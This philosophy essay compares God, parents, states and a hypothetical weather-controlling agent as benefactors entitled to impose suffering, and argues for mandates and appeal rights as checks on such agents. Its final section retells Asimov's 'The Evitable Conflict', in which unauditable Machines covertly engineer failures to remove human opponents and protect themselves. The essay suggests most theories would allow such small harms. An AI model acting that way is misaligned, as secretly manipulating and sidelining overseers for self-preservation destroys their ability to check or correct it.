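Ivan complains that God has no such right. Swinburne (2025), in *Why a Christian God would permit so much human suffering*, answers by comparing God to parents and the state. Parents gave us life and years of care, and a reasonably just state gives us security and often schooling, all before we were old enough to agree to it. Swinburne thinks this entitles them to impose some suffering on us, such as painful medical treatment, a school we dislike, or taxes.

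He places two restrictions on this right. The suffering must not outweigh the benefits that the benefactor has provided and can reasonably be expected to provide. The suffering must also be the only way for the benefactor to make some comparable good possible, though that good may go to someone other than the sufferer. For example, parents may send their daughter to a school she won't enjoy because it will improve relations in the neighborhood. In a war zone, they may let doctors take bone marrow from one baby to save its twin, although the procedure will be very painful. A state under attack may conscript young adults who could easily have left the country.

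By a "comparable" good, Swinburne means one for which the expected value of the benefactor's act is not negative. If the act leads to a good of size $G$ with probability $p$, and otherwise to an evil of size $B$, it passes when

$$pG-(1-p)B\ge 0$$

At even odds, the possible evil can be no larger than the possible good. If the good outcome is 90% likely, the evil can be up to nine times as large as the good. God may therefore take a greater risk with someone who has strong desires to do good and only weak desires to do harm.

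Swinburne argues that God is a far greater benefactor than parents or the state, because they can help us only while God keeps the laws of nature working, and because God can also give us a long and happy life after death. He concludes that God has a much greater right to impose suffering than they do, subject to the same two restrictions.

Swinburne tries to state God's reasons for permitting suffering, which sceptical theists say may be beyond us. He thinks it is a great good to have free choices that seriously affect other people and to form our characters by making them. He argues that even torture makes such a good possible, because it gives people a final choice about what they will become. Someone who endures it rather than betray their friends may become a saint, while a torturer who feels no regret may destroy his moral sense. Swinburne doesn't think the number of people who suffer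 affects the justification, since a reason for permitting one person's suffering would also justify permitting many people's. He also notes that death, which he calls "God's safety barrier", limits how much anyone can suffer on earth.

After James Sterba objected that this would make God unfair, since only some people face such a choice, Swinburne suggested that the others may have to face it after death. He admits the "hard consequence" that nobody can enjoy heaven without first coping with some horrendous evil, or at least trying hard to. He applies this only to people who can make serious moral choices. That leaves out small children, so it's hard to see how torture could give the youngest victims Ivan describes the opportunity that is supposed to justify it.

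### Whether caring for people gives a right to sacrifice them

In *Is God (almost) a consequentialist?*, a reply to Swinburne's 1998 book, McNaughton argues that Swinburne's God is almost as free to harm us as a consequentialist God would be. If heaven can make up for any suffering on earth, the requirement that God benefit each of us overall rules out almost nothing God could do to us here.

McNaughton also denies that human carers have only this one duty. A trustee responsible for a child's finances can't answer every complaint by showing that the child ended up richer. Parents who chose not to educate their daughter could not excuse themselves by saying that she had benefited from them overall. They owe her food, affection, schooling, medical care and protection from other people. We would therefore expect carers to treat their dependants at least as well as strangers must treat them.

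Swinburne's argument relies on the claim that a greater duty to care, once fulfilled, brings greater rights. McNaughton considers three things this might mean:

- Someone with more responsibility for a person has more rights over them. Parents do have more say than grandparents in how a child grows up. But on Swinburne's account God has the same duty as parents, which is to benefit the child overall.
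- Someone who can provide more has more rights. But rich parents have no more rights over their children than poor parents do.
- Someone with a wider range of responsibilities has more rights. A state can conscript people, which no parent can do. But it has this power largely because it protects its citizens' rights, so those rights limit what it may do to them. Even if it can demand great sacrifices when the country is under attack, it may not violate people's rights in peacetime just to make some new good available.

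McNaughton thinks Swinburne wrongly assumes that lack of authority is the only thing that makes it wrong to harm people for the general good. Sometimes it is. A teacher may keep a child in after school, while a passer-by may not. But a teacher who breaks the child's arm wrongs the child, however much authority she has.

Years of good care don't seem to earn a parent the right to do something terrible to a child, and Swinburne's examples don't show otherwise. Taxes and dull schools are ordinary burdens, and the twin's operation prevents a death. Swinburne agrees that it would be monstrous to disable a child so that she could learn fortitude. If God may do this and her parents may not, it can only be because God has given her more or can make it up to her later.

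### A duty not to interfere

Reitan finds a different fault in Swinburne's four conditions. They treat moral duties only as obstacles to permitting evil, but a duty can also require someone to permit it. He therefore proposes that a perfectly good being may permit an evil either if all four conditions hold or if it has a strict obligation that it can't fulfill otherwise. In the second case, the evil need not lead to any greater good.

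Reitan suggests that two duties might together require God never to interfere with human wrongdoing. The first is to respect people's power to make choices that have real consequences, including terrible ones. If God blocked every atrocity, we would be living in something like a police state that had made murder impossible by constantly watching everyone. The second is to treat relevantly similar cases alike. If God stopped only some atrocities, God would be treating similar victims differently for no reason, since God can't claim, as human rescuers can, to lack the means to save everyone.

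Swinburne's account has trouble explaining why God would permit the Holocaust. A world without it would still have contained plenty of freedom, including the freedom to commit atrocities, so it is hard to believe that God had to permit it for freedom's sake. On Reitan's proposal, God permits the Holocaust because it would be wrong for God to intervene, whether or not any good comes of it.

An obvious objection is that a victim's need should outweigh respect for the murderer's choices. Reitan thinks that it may do so for us, but not for God, who can meet the victim's need afterwards. The duty to respect those choices, which we may sometimes override, could then be absolute for God because God can repair the harm. This is difficult to accept, because even if a hospital could heal every wound completely, the police would still have good reason to stop a stabbing. Being stabbed is painful and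 terrifying however well one recovers. Reitan's argument also applies only to harm that people do to one another, so it could not justify letting the storm reach the cities, since a storm makes no choices.

### Whether the sufferer must benefit

Eleonore Stump accepts Ivan's objection and bases her theodicy on it. She thinks God may allow a person to suffer only if the suffering benefits that person and God could not provide the benefit without it. On her account, suffering can lead people to see that their own wills are defective and turn to God for help. Tracy calls it stunningly counterintuitive to suggest that being torn apart by dogs was in the best interests of the child in Ivan's example.

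Mawson's *Theodical Individualism* (2011) compares several versions of the view that God permits suffering only if it benefits the sufferer. In Jeff Jordan's version, each person's suffering must produce a greater good for that person. Stephen Maitzen limits the requirement to undeserved and involuntary suffering, because he sees nothing wrong with God letting people choose to suffer for others. Mawson combines these into what he considers the most plausible version, that God will permit undeserved, involuntary suffering only if it brings the sufferer a net benefit and is needed for that benefit.

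Mawson then argues that even this version is false. Suppose a platoon has to cross dangerous ground, and the safest way is for one soldier to walk well ahead of the others. If someone volunteers, the commander should accept, even though the volunteer will gain nothing. But if nobody volunteers, it seems the commander should choose a soldier by lot and order him forward. Mawson thinks this holds even if the soldiers are all conscripts and the commander knows that the one he sends will be badly wounded. Parents also know that almost any child will suffer in ways that do the child no good, such as being bullied, but we don't conclude that people must not have children.

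Maitzen replies that the commander has an excuse that God lacks. If the commander could transport the whole platoon to safety by snapping his fingers, he would have to do that instead. Similarly, we put people in quarantine only because our medicine is limited. Mawson answers that even God can't do what is logically impossible, such as giving people significant freedom while guaranteeing that they will never use it to inflict pointless suffering on each other. Some goods may therefore be impossible unless some people suffer for the benefit of others.

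That may be so, but the platoon is already in danger when the commander chooses someone. A creator can decide not to put anybody in danger, though its world would then lack certain goods. To put them in danger, it would need a reason to think those goods justify the suffering and proof that it could not get them any other way.

Tracy also rejects the idea that all suffering must serve the sufferer. He thinks a creator must not bring someone into existence whose life will be bad for them overall through no fault of their own. He would also expect a generous God to remove any evil if doing so would improve the balance of good over evil in the world as a whole. But he denies that God has to remove an evil just because doing so would improve the balance in one person's life. He argues that life is a gift God didn't have to give, so someone whose life is good overall can't demand a better one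 if that would leave others worse off.

Like a creator, parents give their children life without having to. A child whose parents beat her still has a strong complaint against them, even if her life is worth living. So a creator's duties don't necessarily end once a life is good on balance, even if Tracy is right that nobody can demand the best possible life.

### Whether the sufferer would consent

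Some philosophers try to justify such harm by appealing to consent. Ron (2025) mentions several proposals in *How reincarnations can resolve moral issues for non-sufferer-focused theodicies*. William Alston suggested that God might obtain the sufferer's consent afterwards. Others appeal to the consent the sufferer would have given if asked, or to consent we gave before birth.

Mawson tests the idea of later consent with a version of the bone marrow case. A boy will die unless he gets marrow from a sibling who does not yet exist. His parents, who were already considering another child, have a daughter, partly to save him. The operation hurts her and has to take place when she is a few months old. But her parents love her for her own sake and give her a very good life, which she would have had even without the operation. When she is old enough to understand, she is glad that they let the doctors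 operate. Mawson thinks the parents acted permissibly. He claims only that suffering can be justifiable if the sufferer later has good reason to accept it, not that the daughter's later approval made the pain voluntary at the time.

He even argues that her parents would have wronged her by sparing her, because she would have grown up watching her brother die and lost the honor of saving him. A loving sister could plausibly feel this way, but another might not, and the parents have to decide before they know how their daughter will feel.

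Maitzen imagines someone who creates a cloned child and treats it very well until the last minute of its life, then lets another person abuse it to death to show onlookers how terrible child abuse is. Mawson agrees that this is wrong. But he would allow a child to be severely tortured if nothing else could save three other children from being tortured to death, and if the victim would survive, later receive compensation and accept the reason. He reports that the philosopher Jerome Gellman has the opposite intuition.

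Later consent is weak evidence when the benefactor has shaped the person who gives it. The girl loves her brother partly because her parents brought her up to. A god could presumably make anyone approve of anything, and a merely powerful agent might do the same with enough control over what people learn. The girl's approval would be stronger evidence if she had been free to withhold it and had heard the case against what her parents did.

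What someone would have agreed to is a better guide when nobody can ask them and the harm is for their own good, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient. It is less reliable when the harm is for other people's good and the agent already knows who will die, because the victim then faces certain death instead of a small risk.

Dustin Crummett suggests judging God's whole policy of allowing suffering instead of each case. A person might lose from a particular evil but gain more from living in a world where such evils are possible. Ron objects that many people die too young to receive these gains, and proposes that God gives them further lives on earth so that they can. A government that defended a harmful policy in a similar way would need to make sure that the people it harmed lived to share the benefits.

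### Engulfing and defeating evil

The philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams thought theodicies pay too little attention to the worst evils. She called an evil horrendous if suffering or doing it gives reason to doubt whether a person's life can be a great good to that person. Examples in Vitale's *Horrendous Evils and the Ethical Perfection of God* (2012) include child abuse, torture intended to destroy someone's personality, and accidentally running over one's own child.

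Adams distinguishes between engulfing such an evil and defeating it. God engulfs an evil by giving the victim enough good to vastly outweigh it. God defeats an evil by making it part of something good in the victim's life that could not have existed without that evil. Roderick Chisholm, who introduced this idea of defeat, required the whole to be at least as good as it would have been without the evil. An ugly brown patch can similarly make a painting more beautiful.

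Suppose a person's torture has a value of −100 and heaven has a value of 10,000. The total is 9,900, so heaven engulfs the torture. But the total would have been 10,000 without the torture, so the torture is not defeated and remains a loss. Now suppose that having been tortured allows the victim a closeness to God worth 300 that isn't possible in any other way. The total rises to 10,200, more than it would have been without the torture. These numbers don't measure what Adams cared about most, which was whether the victim could find a positive meaning in what had happened.

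Adams argued that a God who valued each person would have to defeat the horrendous evils in that person's life. She thought that victims of horrors could share something with God, who suffered a horror in Christ's crucifixion, and that this would deepen their closeness to God after death. According to Ron, critics reply that this could help only some victims, and that Adams doesn't show that horrors always have this effect.

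Defeat is a more demanding standard than compensation, but meeting it does not give anyone permission to cause the evil. A woman might survive a kidnapping, start a charity for other victims, and come to consider that work the best thing in her life. The kidnapper would be no less guilty. Adams thought it was futile to look for God's reasons for permitting horrors. She held that God has no obligations to us, just as we have none to ladybugs, because the difference in size is too great.

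The same difference in size led her to hold God mainly responsible for horrors. People can cause more suffering than they can imagine, so she thought they could not bear the whole blame for it. Vitale compares blaming them to blaming a small child who gets run over after his mother leaves him to play beside a busy highway. The comparison is apt, but it counts against the claim about ladybugs, because we blame the mother for failing to give the child the care she owed him, and his ignorance made her duty greater.

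### The rich man's gold

Seana Shiffrin, a philosopher of law, devised a case in which someone clearly gains overall but still has reason to complain. A rich man wants to share his wealth with people on a nearby island but has no way to communicate with them. He flies over and drops cubes of gold worth $5 million each. One of them hits a man and breaks his arm. The man is better off with the gold and a broken arm than he was before, and he may well be glad it happened. But Shiffrin thinks the donor is still answerable for the injury, and that giving the man the gold doesn't remove that responsibility.

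In a case of Vitale's, you are hanging from a cliff and I can pull you up only by breaking your arm. You suffer the same injury as the islander and, like him, end up better off overall. But I have saved you from a worse injury, whereas the islander was in no danger before the gold fell on him. Philosophers call the gold a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't prevent a greater harm. Breaking someone's arm without consent to save them from something worse is much easier to justify than breaking it to make them rich.

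In both cases, the person who breaks an arm is also the one who benefits. The benefit can also go to someone else, which gives four kinds of case:

| | The person harmed benefits | Other people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a greater harm | Breaking an arm to pull someone up a cliff | Sending one soldier ahead to protect a platoon |
| Providing a pure benefit | Dropping gold that breaks an arm | Torturing a child for a harmony that the child will not share |

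Vitale argues that the dominant kind of theodicy, in which God causes or permits horrors for the sake of a pure benefit, fails because it ignores this difference. McNaughton similarly allows that torturing an innocent person might be right to prevent a nuclear war, but not to make a good situation even better. Swinburne accepts that God could have made free people who found it much easier to be good, in a world with few evils. They would have had less opportunity to become saints, but nothing terrible would have happened to them. Swinburne's God therefore looks more like the man with the gold than the rescuer, and the harms he is responsible for are far worse than a broken arm.

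Swinburne could say that sainthood is worth much more than gold, but raising the value of the gift doesn't obviously solve the problem. If each cube were worth $50 million, the islander would have more reason to be glad, but the donor would have no more right to decide for him.

Shiffrin used the case to raise doubts about having children. Parents expose a child to serious harm to give it the benefits of life, and they do not rescue it from anything, because it did not exist before they had it. She didn't conclude that having children is always wrong. But if she is right, Mawson can't simply assume that parents do nothing questionable when they have a child who will suffer, and then use their example as evidence of what God may do.

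### Benefactors who are not gods

A lifeguard who saved a swimmer last summer may not drown her this summer to save two other people. Saving her gave him no claim to the rest of her life, even though she would still have lived a year longer because of him. Likewise, if the weather agent has protected the valley from ten earlier storms, that gives it no more right to send the next one through.

Past protection can justify some smaller demands. The woman may owe taxes to help pay for controlling the weather, and perhaps she should accept a night without power when it is her turn. These demands are reasonable because everyone who benefits shares the burden. They would be much less reasonable if the agent always chose her valley, even if she still gained more from its protection than she lost.

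Letting an agent's rights grow with people's dependence on it would also be dangerous. A government could then gain more rights over its citizens by destroying their other sources of food and feeding them itself. Dependence usually gives a benefactor more duties, because the people it looks after can't easily leave or get help elsewhere.

In version B, the agent has a better argument than its past generosity, because diverting the storm would prevent 2,000 deaths. This puts the case in the same part of the table as the platoon. But the commander has to send someone from a group that is already in danger, while the woman is safe until the agent acts. The greater harm the agent would prevent is to other people, so it can't defend itself as the rescuer at the cliff could.

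An agent with limited power also can't promise compensation after death, as Swinburne's God can. If a diverted storm breaks the woman's arm and ruins her crops, the agent can pay for her treatment and replace what she lost. It would owe her this even if diverting the storm was right. If the storm kills her, the agent can't compensate her or ask whether she accepts its reasons. It could have asked everyone in the valley whether they accepted those reasons before any storm was coming, and offered to pay for those who wanted to move.

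## What greater power forbids and what it requires

A lifeguard who can reach only one of two swimmers does nothing wrong by leaving the other to drown. She has the necessity excuse, which is that an agent may permit a harm if every way of preventing it would lead to something at least as bad. How often an agent has this excuse depends on what it can do. If $A$ is the set of acts open to the agent and $H(a)$ is the total harm that follows from act $a$, then giving the agent more options, so that $A$ grows to $A'$, can lower the least harm it has to accept but never raise it:

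$$\min_{a\in A'}H(a)\ \le\ \min_{a\in A}H(a)\quad\text{whenever }A\subseteq A'$$

A lifeguard who can save only one of two swimmers has an excuse for leaving the other. She would lose that excuse if she had a boat and could save both. An agent that could do anything would seem never to have this excuse, because it could always save everyone.

### An agent that is never stuck

In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), the political philosopher Sterba argues against God's existence. He starts from the Pauline Principle and applies it to permitting evil as well as doing it. He allows humans exceptions when the evil is trivial, easily repaired, or the only way to prevent a far greater harm to innocent people.

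*On James Sterba's Refutation of Theistic Arguments to Justify Suffering* (Reichenbach, 2021) describes Sterba's view that these exceptions exist only because human power is limited, so God can't appeal to any of them. We may have to leave two people to be robbed and assaulted because we can save only five others who are nearer. God could save all seven, and could step in as early as necessary. One of Sterba's examples is the 1998 murder of Matthew Shepard, whose attackers drove him from a bar to a remote place. A flat tire in the parking lot would have saved his life and taken from his attackers only a freedom they should not have had.

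Because the Pauline Principle has exceptions, Sterba rests his argument on three narrower requirements that he thinks have none:

1. Prevent the horrendous consequences of wrongdoing when you can easily do so without violating anyone's rights.
2. Do not permit such consequences in order to give people goods that they would morally prefer not to have.
3. Do not permit them in order to provide goods that you could provide in countless unobjectionable ways.

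Parents who let someone brutally assault their child to build the child's character would break the third requirement, since there are better ways to build character. Sterba then sorts every good that God might give us by whether we have a right to it and whether it could exist without serious wrongdoing:

| | Could exist without wrongdoing | Depends on wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| We have a right to it | Freedom from assault (requirement 1) | Medical care after an assault (requirement 2) |
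| We have no right to it | The opportunity to be friends with God (requirement 3) | The chance to comfort a victim (requirement 2) |

If the requirements hold and the table covers every good, no good can justify God in permitting a horror. Since horrors happen, Sterba concludes that there is no all-good, all-powerful God.

Sterba expects God to behave like an ideally just state. Such a state restrains attackers to protect their victims, but doesn't police every unkindness, because that would take away freedoms that matter more. Sterba's God would let wrongdoers make plans and take the first steps, and would block only the last step. If bystanders tried to help, God would make sure they succeeded. If nobody tried, God would prevent the worst and let some harm happen, so that people's choices still mattered. Burns (2021), in *Evil and Divine Power*, reports Sterba's example of deer caught in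 a forest fire. If we fail to rescue them, God sends rain, but only after the flames have singed some of them.

Burns thinks this concedes too much. Sterba says that nobody may permit an evil just to provide a new good, and that God never has to permit one evil to prevent another. God would then have no justification for letting the singed deer suffer either, since they suffer to give us a chance to improve our characters. Burns therefore finds Sterba's argument stronger than he claims, but she avoids its conclusion by denying that God has unlimited power.

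Reichenbach also argues that Sterba's principles would require God to remove every evil, but he takes this as a reason to reject them. People judge suffering by comparison, as when doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 1 to 10. If nobody ever felt anything worse than a 3, a 3 would seem horrendous, and God would have to remove that too. But a stubbed toe would not become as bad as torture just because nobody was tortured any more, even if people complained about it as much.

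### Whether an all-powerful agent could still have an excuse

Sterba's argument requires that God have more options than we do and that no important good logically depend on permitting a horror. He argues that if logic kept God from preventing an evil when only practical obstacles stood in our way, God would be less powerful than we are, which is impossible.

This inference is doubtful, because some goods are easier for the weak to give. A beginner at chess can give another beginner an honest win, while an unbeatable player can only lose on purpose. That doesn't make the unbeatable player weak. Similarly, people who live far from any protector can learn to manage without one, but an agent that always watches over people can't give them that experience. Only an extraordinary good could justify a horror, and perhaps no such good exists, but Sterba can't rule it out by pointing to God's power.

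Some critics appeal to the victims' consent. Sterba says that God could be justified in permitting a horror only if the victims or their representatives had given informed consent. *In Answer to the Pauline Principle* (Coetsee, 2023) argues that victims could reasonably accept their suffering if God had no other way to secure some greater good and also gave them heavenly comforts. For Coetsee, that good is a kind of free will, because she thinks wrongdoers would eventually become unable even to intend a horror if God always blocked the last step.

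Sterba replies that nobody in an ideally just state would complain if would-be murderers stopped forming plans to murder. He adds that the greatest good God can offer is friendship with himself, which God could offer without permitting any horrors, so victims would be unreasonable to accept the bargain. Coetsee asks what victims could accept if there were no other way, and Sterba argues that there was one. Her appeal to consent works only if God already has the necessity excuse, so it doesn't replace that excuse.

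Collins (2022), in *Major Gaps in Sterba's New Atheological Argument from Evil*, imagines that we all consented to our lives before we were born. Sterba asks who could have given that consent. A person has different values at 10 than at 80, and a soul that had not yet lived would lack the experience of both ages.

Russell (2022), who also argues against God's existence, raises a different objection in *A Dilemma for Sterba*. He denies that Sterba's requirements are necessarily true as they stand. Sterba could modify them so that they forbid permitting a horror only when no good logically requires it. But sceptical theists can then say that such a good may exist beyond our understanding, and Sterba can answer only that this is unlikely. Russell concludes that Sterba has either an unsound proof or a weak argument from probability.

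In *Forty Contributors* (2023), his reply to forty papers about his argument, Sterba answers that the first requirement already includes an unstated condition that no other goods are at stake. That condition makes the requirement hard to deny, but Russell still seems to be right, since sceptical theists say that we can't know when it is met. In *Sterba's Logical Argument from Evil and the God Who Walks Away* (2022), Wielenberg thinks that Sterba's argument is not decisive, but that believers can answer a revised version only by accepting something deeply at odds with commonsense morality.

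Even a very powerful agent, such as a government, has limits, and outsiders may not know them well enough to prove that it had a better option. But we normally expect an agent that pleads necessity to show that it didn't. An agent with two options has to rule out one alternative, while an agent with a thousand has to rule out 999. Greater power therefore makes necessity harder to prove, even when the plea is true.

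### When the power to repair forbids interference

Sterba argues that none of the three exceptions to the Pauline Principle is available to God because all three depend on weakness, but this is clearly true only of the third. The first exception covers trivial harms, and a harm is no less trivial when a powerful agent permits it. The second covers harms that are easily repaired, and it should expand as power grows because a more powerful agent can easily repair more harms.

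Swinburne (2023), in *Response to Papers Critiquing “God’s Moral Goodness”*, holds that the same general principles bind God and humans but apply differently to agents with different degrees of power, knowledge and freedom. Reitan (2022), in *Divine Omnipotence, Divine Sovereignty and Moral Constraints on the Prevention of Evil*, uses such a difference to argue that God's power might make it wrong for God to stop horrors. In his earlier theodicy, Reitan had already suggested that God must respect wrongdoers' choices because God can repair the harm they do. In his reply to Sterba, he develops this suggestion into an argument from the Pauline Principle itself.

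Reitan thinks Sterba applies the principle in the wrong place. Sterba asks what could justify God in permitting a horror, but stopping one usually means overriding someone's free choice, and Reitan suggests that this is an evil too. He borrows W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is a duty that holds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. If Bob is hurting my child, I have a prima facie duty to leave Bob free and a weightier duty to protect my child, so I may restrain him. Reitan makes four claims that together would prevent God from reasoning in this way:

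1. It is prima facie wrong to constrain anyone's freedom to act for good or ill, even when they are about to commit a horror.
2. If nothing justifies the constraint, using it to prevent the horror is doing evil so that good may come of it.
3. The duty to be good to the victim justifies the constraint only if the agent has no other way to be just as good to the victim.
4. God always has another way, because God can completely repair what horrors do to people's lives.

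For the fourth claim he relies on Marilyn Adams's view that God can engulf and defeat any horror.

Reitan illustrates the reasoning with a teacher who sees a bully threatening another child at recess. She might leave the children to sort it out until the bully threatened harm she could not repair. He admits that our intuitions about this case are unclear. Teachers can repair very little, especially when feelings are hurt, and they can't foresee how a fight will go, so the teacher may well step in at once. But if she could repair more, she could wait longer, and an agent that could repair everything might never be justified in stepping in.

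The reasoning is plausible for small harms, such as a scuffle over a ball, but weaker when the harm is horrendous. Reitan agrees with Sterba that it would be better for a horror never to have happened than for God to redeem it afterwards. Sterba compares heavenly compensation to giving a prize to a runner who was kept out of the race. If the victim has lost something that compensation can't replace, redeeming the horror is not as good for her as preventing it, and God's power to redeem it doesn't remove the justification for stepping in.

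The other weakness is that if God can compensate the victim for being tortured, God can also compensate the torturer for being restrained. Reitan could reply that compensation doesn't excuse a wrong that God does, whereas the torture is a wrong that God only permits. But then the argument no longer rests mainly on God's power to repair harm, and it depends heavily on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

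Reitan offers four claims and says that Sterba has not refuted them, and so has not proved that God and horrors are incompatible. He doesn't say that the claims are true.

### Whether powerful agents can merely allow harm

Sterba says that failing to give someone what they have a right to, when you alone could easily do so, is "morally equivalent to a doing". He defends this with an example from Johnston (2023), in *How Did Evil Come into the World?*. The parents of a 16-year-old decide not to supervise him closely. He buys a baseball bat and beats a schoolmate so badly that the schoolmate never fully recovers, while a teacher looks on. Johnston says the teacher permitted the attack, but the parents permitted only their son's freedom. Sterba agrees, but then imagines the parents standing beside the teacher and doing nothing. Nobody would accept their earlier decision to give their son some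 independence as an excuse. An agent that sees everything and can act anywhere is always in the position of the parents in Sterba's version.

Sunstein and Vermeule doubt that governments can merely allow harm, because a government always chooses among policies for regulating what people do, and leaving something alone is one of them. They apply this to the death penalty, citing a study that estimated each execution prevented about 18 murders. If that were true, a government that refused to execute anyone would be choosing a policy under which more innocent people died. Sunstein and Vermeule make their conclusion conditional on such evidence being right, and other economists soon disputed the estimate.

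In *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required* (2005), the legal scholar Carol Steiker replied that a government can be responsible for what it fails to prevent without being responsible in the same way as for what it does. A state that executes someone kills that person on purpose and has to show that the killing is a just punishment, whereas a state that fails to deter a murder doesn't aim at the victim's death. Without a difference like this, it would be hard to object to executing murderers' children if that deterred even more murders.

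Sunstein and Vermeule seem right that powerful agents are responsible for the harm they allow, and Steiker seems right that allowing a death is still not the same as killing. If it were, an agent that could prevent almost any death would already have killed nearly everyone who died while it could have helped. It could then kill one person to save two and claim to have reduced the number of people it killed. That would leave little of any constraint against killing. Treating the two as the same would also make the agent's power a reason to kill people, when it is only a reason to help them.

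The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore still holds. But an agent that was never far away, busy or afraid needs another reason for letting someone die, such as a constraint against the only means of rescue. Reitan thinks respect for freedom provides such a constraint. He also has a second argument, about who may rule.

### The kindly master

Sterba observes that nearly everyone would condemn superheroes who stood by while people were attacked. Reitan agrees that we might welcome a Superman of limited power who stopped the crimes he happened to hear about. But a Superman who could stop everything he thought unjust would in effect be making public policy. If he prevented executives from exploiting workers or harming the environment, even where the law allowed it, he would have imposed a new economic system. Reitan compares this to powerful aliens who abolish every elected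 government and rule by sensible laws, which would still give people grounds for complaint.

God is far more powerful than the aliens, so using even a small part of that power to police wrongdoing would make God the ruler of the world. Reitan thinks this may be wrong without some kind of consent from the governed, and that humanity has arguably never sincerely given it.

If Reitan is right, believers have to give up the doctrine of divine sovereignty, which holds that God governs the world. John Calvin, for example, taught that nothing happens except by God's decision. Reitan accepts this consequence and even thinks believers should hope the doctrine is false. He believes Sterba has shown that if God does govern the world, God is not good in anything like the way a just state is.

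Daniel Molto, another of Sterba's critics, similarly suggests that God has given humanity a right to run its own affairs, like the sovereignty that international law gives to states. Sterba replies that good people would rather have God prevent horrors than enjoy a good that depended on those horrors, and that even the wrongdoers would agree if they repented. The reply is strong because the victims seem to gain least from humanity's independence. It is also unclear why a rescue would need humanity's consent. If a woman being attacked shouts for help, her own consent is surely enough to justify rescuing her, even if it doesn't authorize anyone to govern the world.

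The political philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), gives a reason to worry about unchecked power even when its owner uses it kindly. On his view, you are free only if nobody can interfere with you at will. If someone has that power over you, Pettit calls it domination, even if they never use it. A slave with a kind master may be able to do whatever he likes all his life, but this depends on the master staying kind, so the slave has reason to flatter him and watch his moods.

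One person can also interfere with another without dominating them. In another of Pettit's examples, someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it tonight and he refuses, he interferes with her, but on terms she set and can change.

If Pettit is right, a benevolent agent that nobody can check dominates everyone within its reach. Neither being kinder nor holding back would solve the problem, because the agent could still interfere if it changed its mind. Pettit's view therefore gives Reitan less support than one might expect. A God who never stopped a crime would have as much power over us as one who stopped them all, and people would still be victims of crime.

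Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher, objects to Pettit's view with the case of a gentle giant who is stronger, faster and cleverer than anyone else in his community. The giant could easily rule the others, but he dislikes the idea and lives alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the giant's neighbors are no less free because of him, since he is so unlikely to interfere. Kramer seems right about a giant who keeps to himself and whose character everyone knows. His argument seems weaker for an agent that people depend on every day and whose intentions they can't check, because they have to keep guessing what it will do.

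An all-powerful God might be unable to avoid dominating people in Pettit's sense, and it would be strange to blame God for that. But a government or a weather agent can let others overrule it, so Pettit's argument implies that it should accept such checks as well as use its power well.

### More ways to turn the storm

The necessity excuse works well for the weather agent in version B because its only options are to kill the woman in the valley or let 2,000 people die. Suppose it also learns to weaken the storm, so that three people die in the cities and nobody dies in the valley. Diverting the storm through the valley would now save only three more people in the cities than weakening it. If diverting it counts as killing, and the agent may kill only when it saves at least 100 people for each person it kills, then it was allowed to divert the storm before but must weaken it now.

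Three people will then die, whereas only one would have died if the agent had never learned to weaken storms. Adding an option can't raise the least possible harm, but it can stop an agent that respects constraints from choosing the least harmful act. This result is odd but perhaps right, since the agent no longer has to kill anybody.

If the agent could also hold the storm offshore until it broke up, though this would mean losing a week's fishing, it would have no excuse for killing the woman or letting the three die. It could not plead necessity on Thursday if it had ignored this option on Monday. Sterba's point that God could act earlier applies to any agent with fair warning.

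The ability to compensate can reduce how much good is needed to justify a harm. Suppose the woman is safely away and the diverted storm would damage only her roof, which the agent can repair by the weekend. Sterba's second exception would then allow the agent to divert the storm for a much smaller good than saving 2,000 lives, perhaps even to keep the cities' power on. It would not apply if the storm destroyed her late husband's letters, however much the agent paid her.

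Reitan's argument gives the agent no excuse for letting a storm hit the cities, but it would be relevant if farmers were seeding clouds to take their neighbors' rain. The agent could disable their equipment, or it could replace the lost rain and leave the dispute to a court. It has a good reason to choose the second option when it can repair the harm completely and at once. If the seeding were about to cause a flood that would drown people, the agent should disable the equipment.

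A mandate matters most when the agent acts repeatedly. The agent doesn't need one to stop a single deadly storm over an empty valley, just as a passer-by doesn't need one to pull a child out of a river. But if it steers every storm for 20 years, it decides which valleys people can live in, and somebody should have authorized it to do that.

A vote across the continent would give the agent a mandate of sorts, but ten million people in the cities would easily outvote the valley. The woman would then depend on the majority's goodwill instead of the agent's. To have some control of her own, she would need to know in advance the rules for diverting storms and be able to appeal a decision to someone who could overrule the agent. The agent could also give the valley's residents a veto that they could withdraw or restore at a day's notice, much as Pettit's drinker sets the terms for her key.

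These checks would slow the agent down. If a storm is an hour away and a hearing takes two hours, the agent will have to act without a hearing or let 2,000 people die. The people of the valley and the cities could agree beforehand on what the agent should do in such an emergency, and on who would review its decision afterwards.

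## What fictional powerful agents show

Reviewing an agent's decisions is only useful if the reviewers can tell a good decision from a bad one. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), four supercomputers called Machines each manage the economy of one region of Earth, and they have become too complicated for any human to check.

### The Machines and their opponents

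The Machines have ended war, famine and unemployment. Like all of Asimov's robots, they obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. But small things have started to go wrong. World Steel produces too much, and a canal in Mexico is two months late. An iodine plant goes bankrupt because the Machine lets a more efficient rival open in the same city without warning the plant's manager, Rama Vrasayana.

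Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, notices that many of the people involved belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who oppose the Machines. He suspects them of ignoring instructions to make the Machines look bad, and he plans to outlaw the Society. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot psychology, thinks he has it backwards:

1. Disobedience can't explain the errors. A Machine learns how far each executive tends to stray from its instructions, and it can bias the next ones so that his disobedience produces the right result.
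2. The Machines work for all of humanity, so for them the First Law means that they must not harm humanity or let it come to harm.
3. Economic disruption is what harms humanity most, and nothing would cause more of it than the loss of the Machines.
4. The Machines therefore protect themselves first, by arranging small failures that push their opponents out of important jobs.

Calvin says that a Machine can do only minimal harm to anyone, and only to save a greater number. Vrasayana, for example, becomes an engineer at the rival plant, with less pay and responsibility. Most of the theories discussed so far would permit a harm this small if it really kept the peace for Earth's 3.3 billion people. Even Sterba allows exceptions for evils that are trivial or easily repaired.

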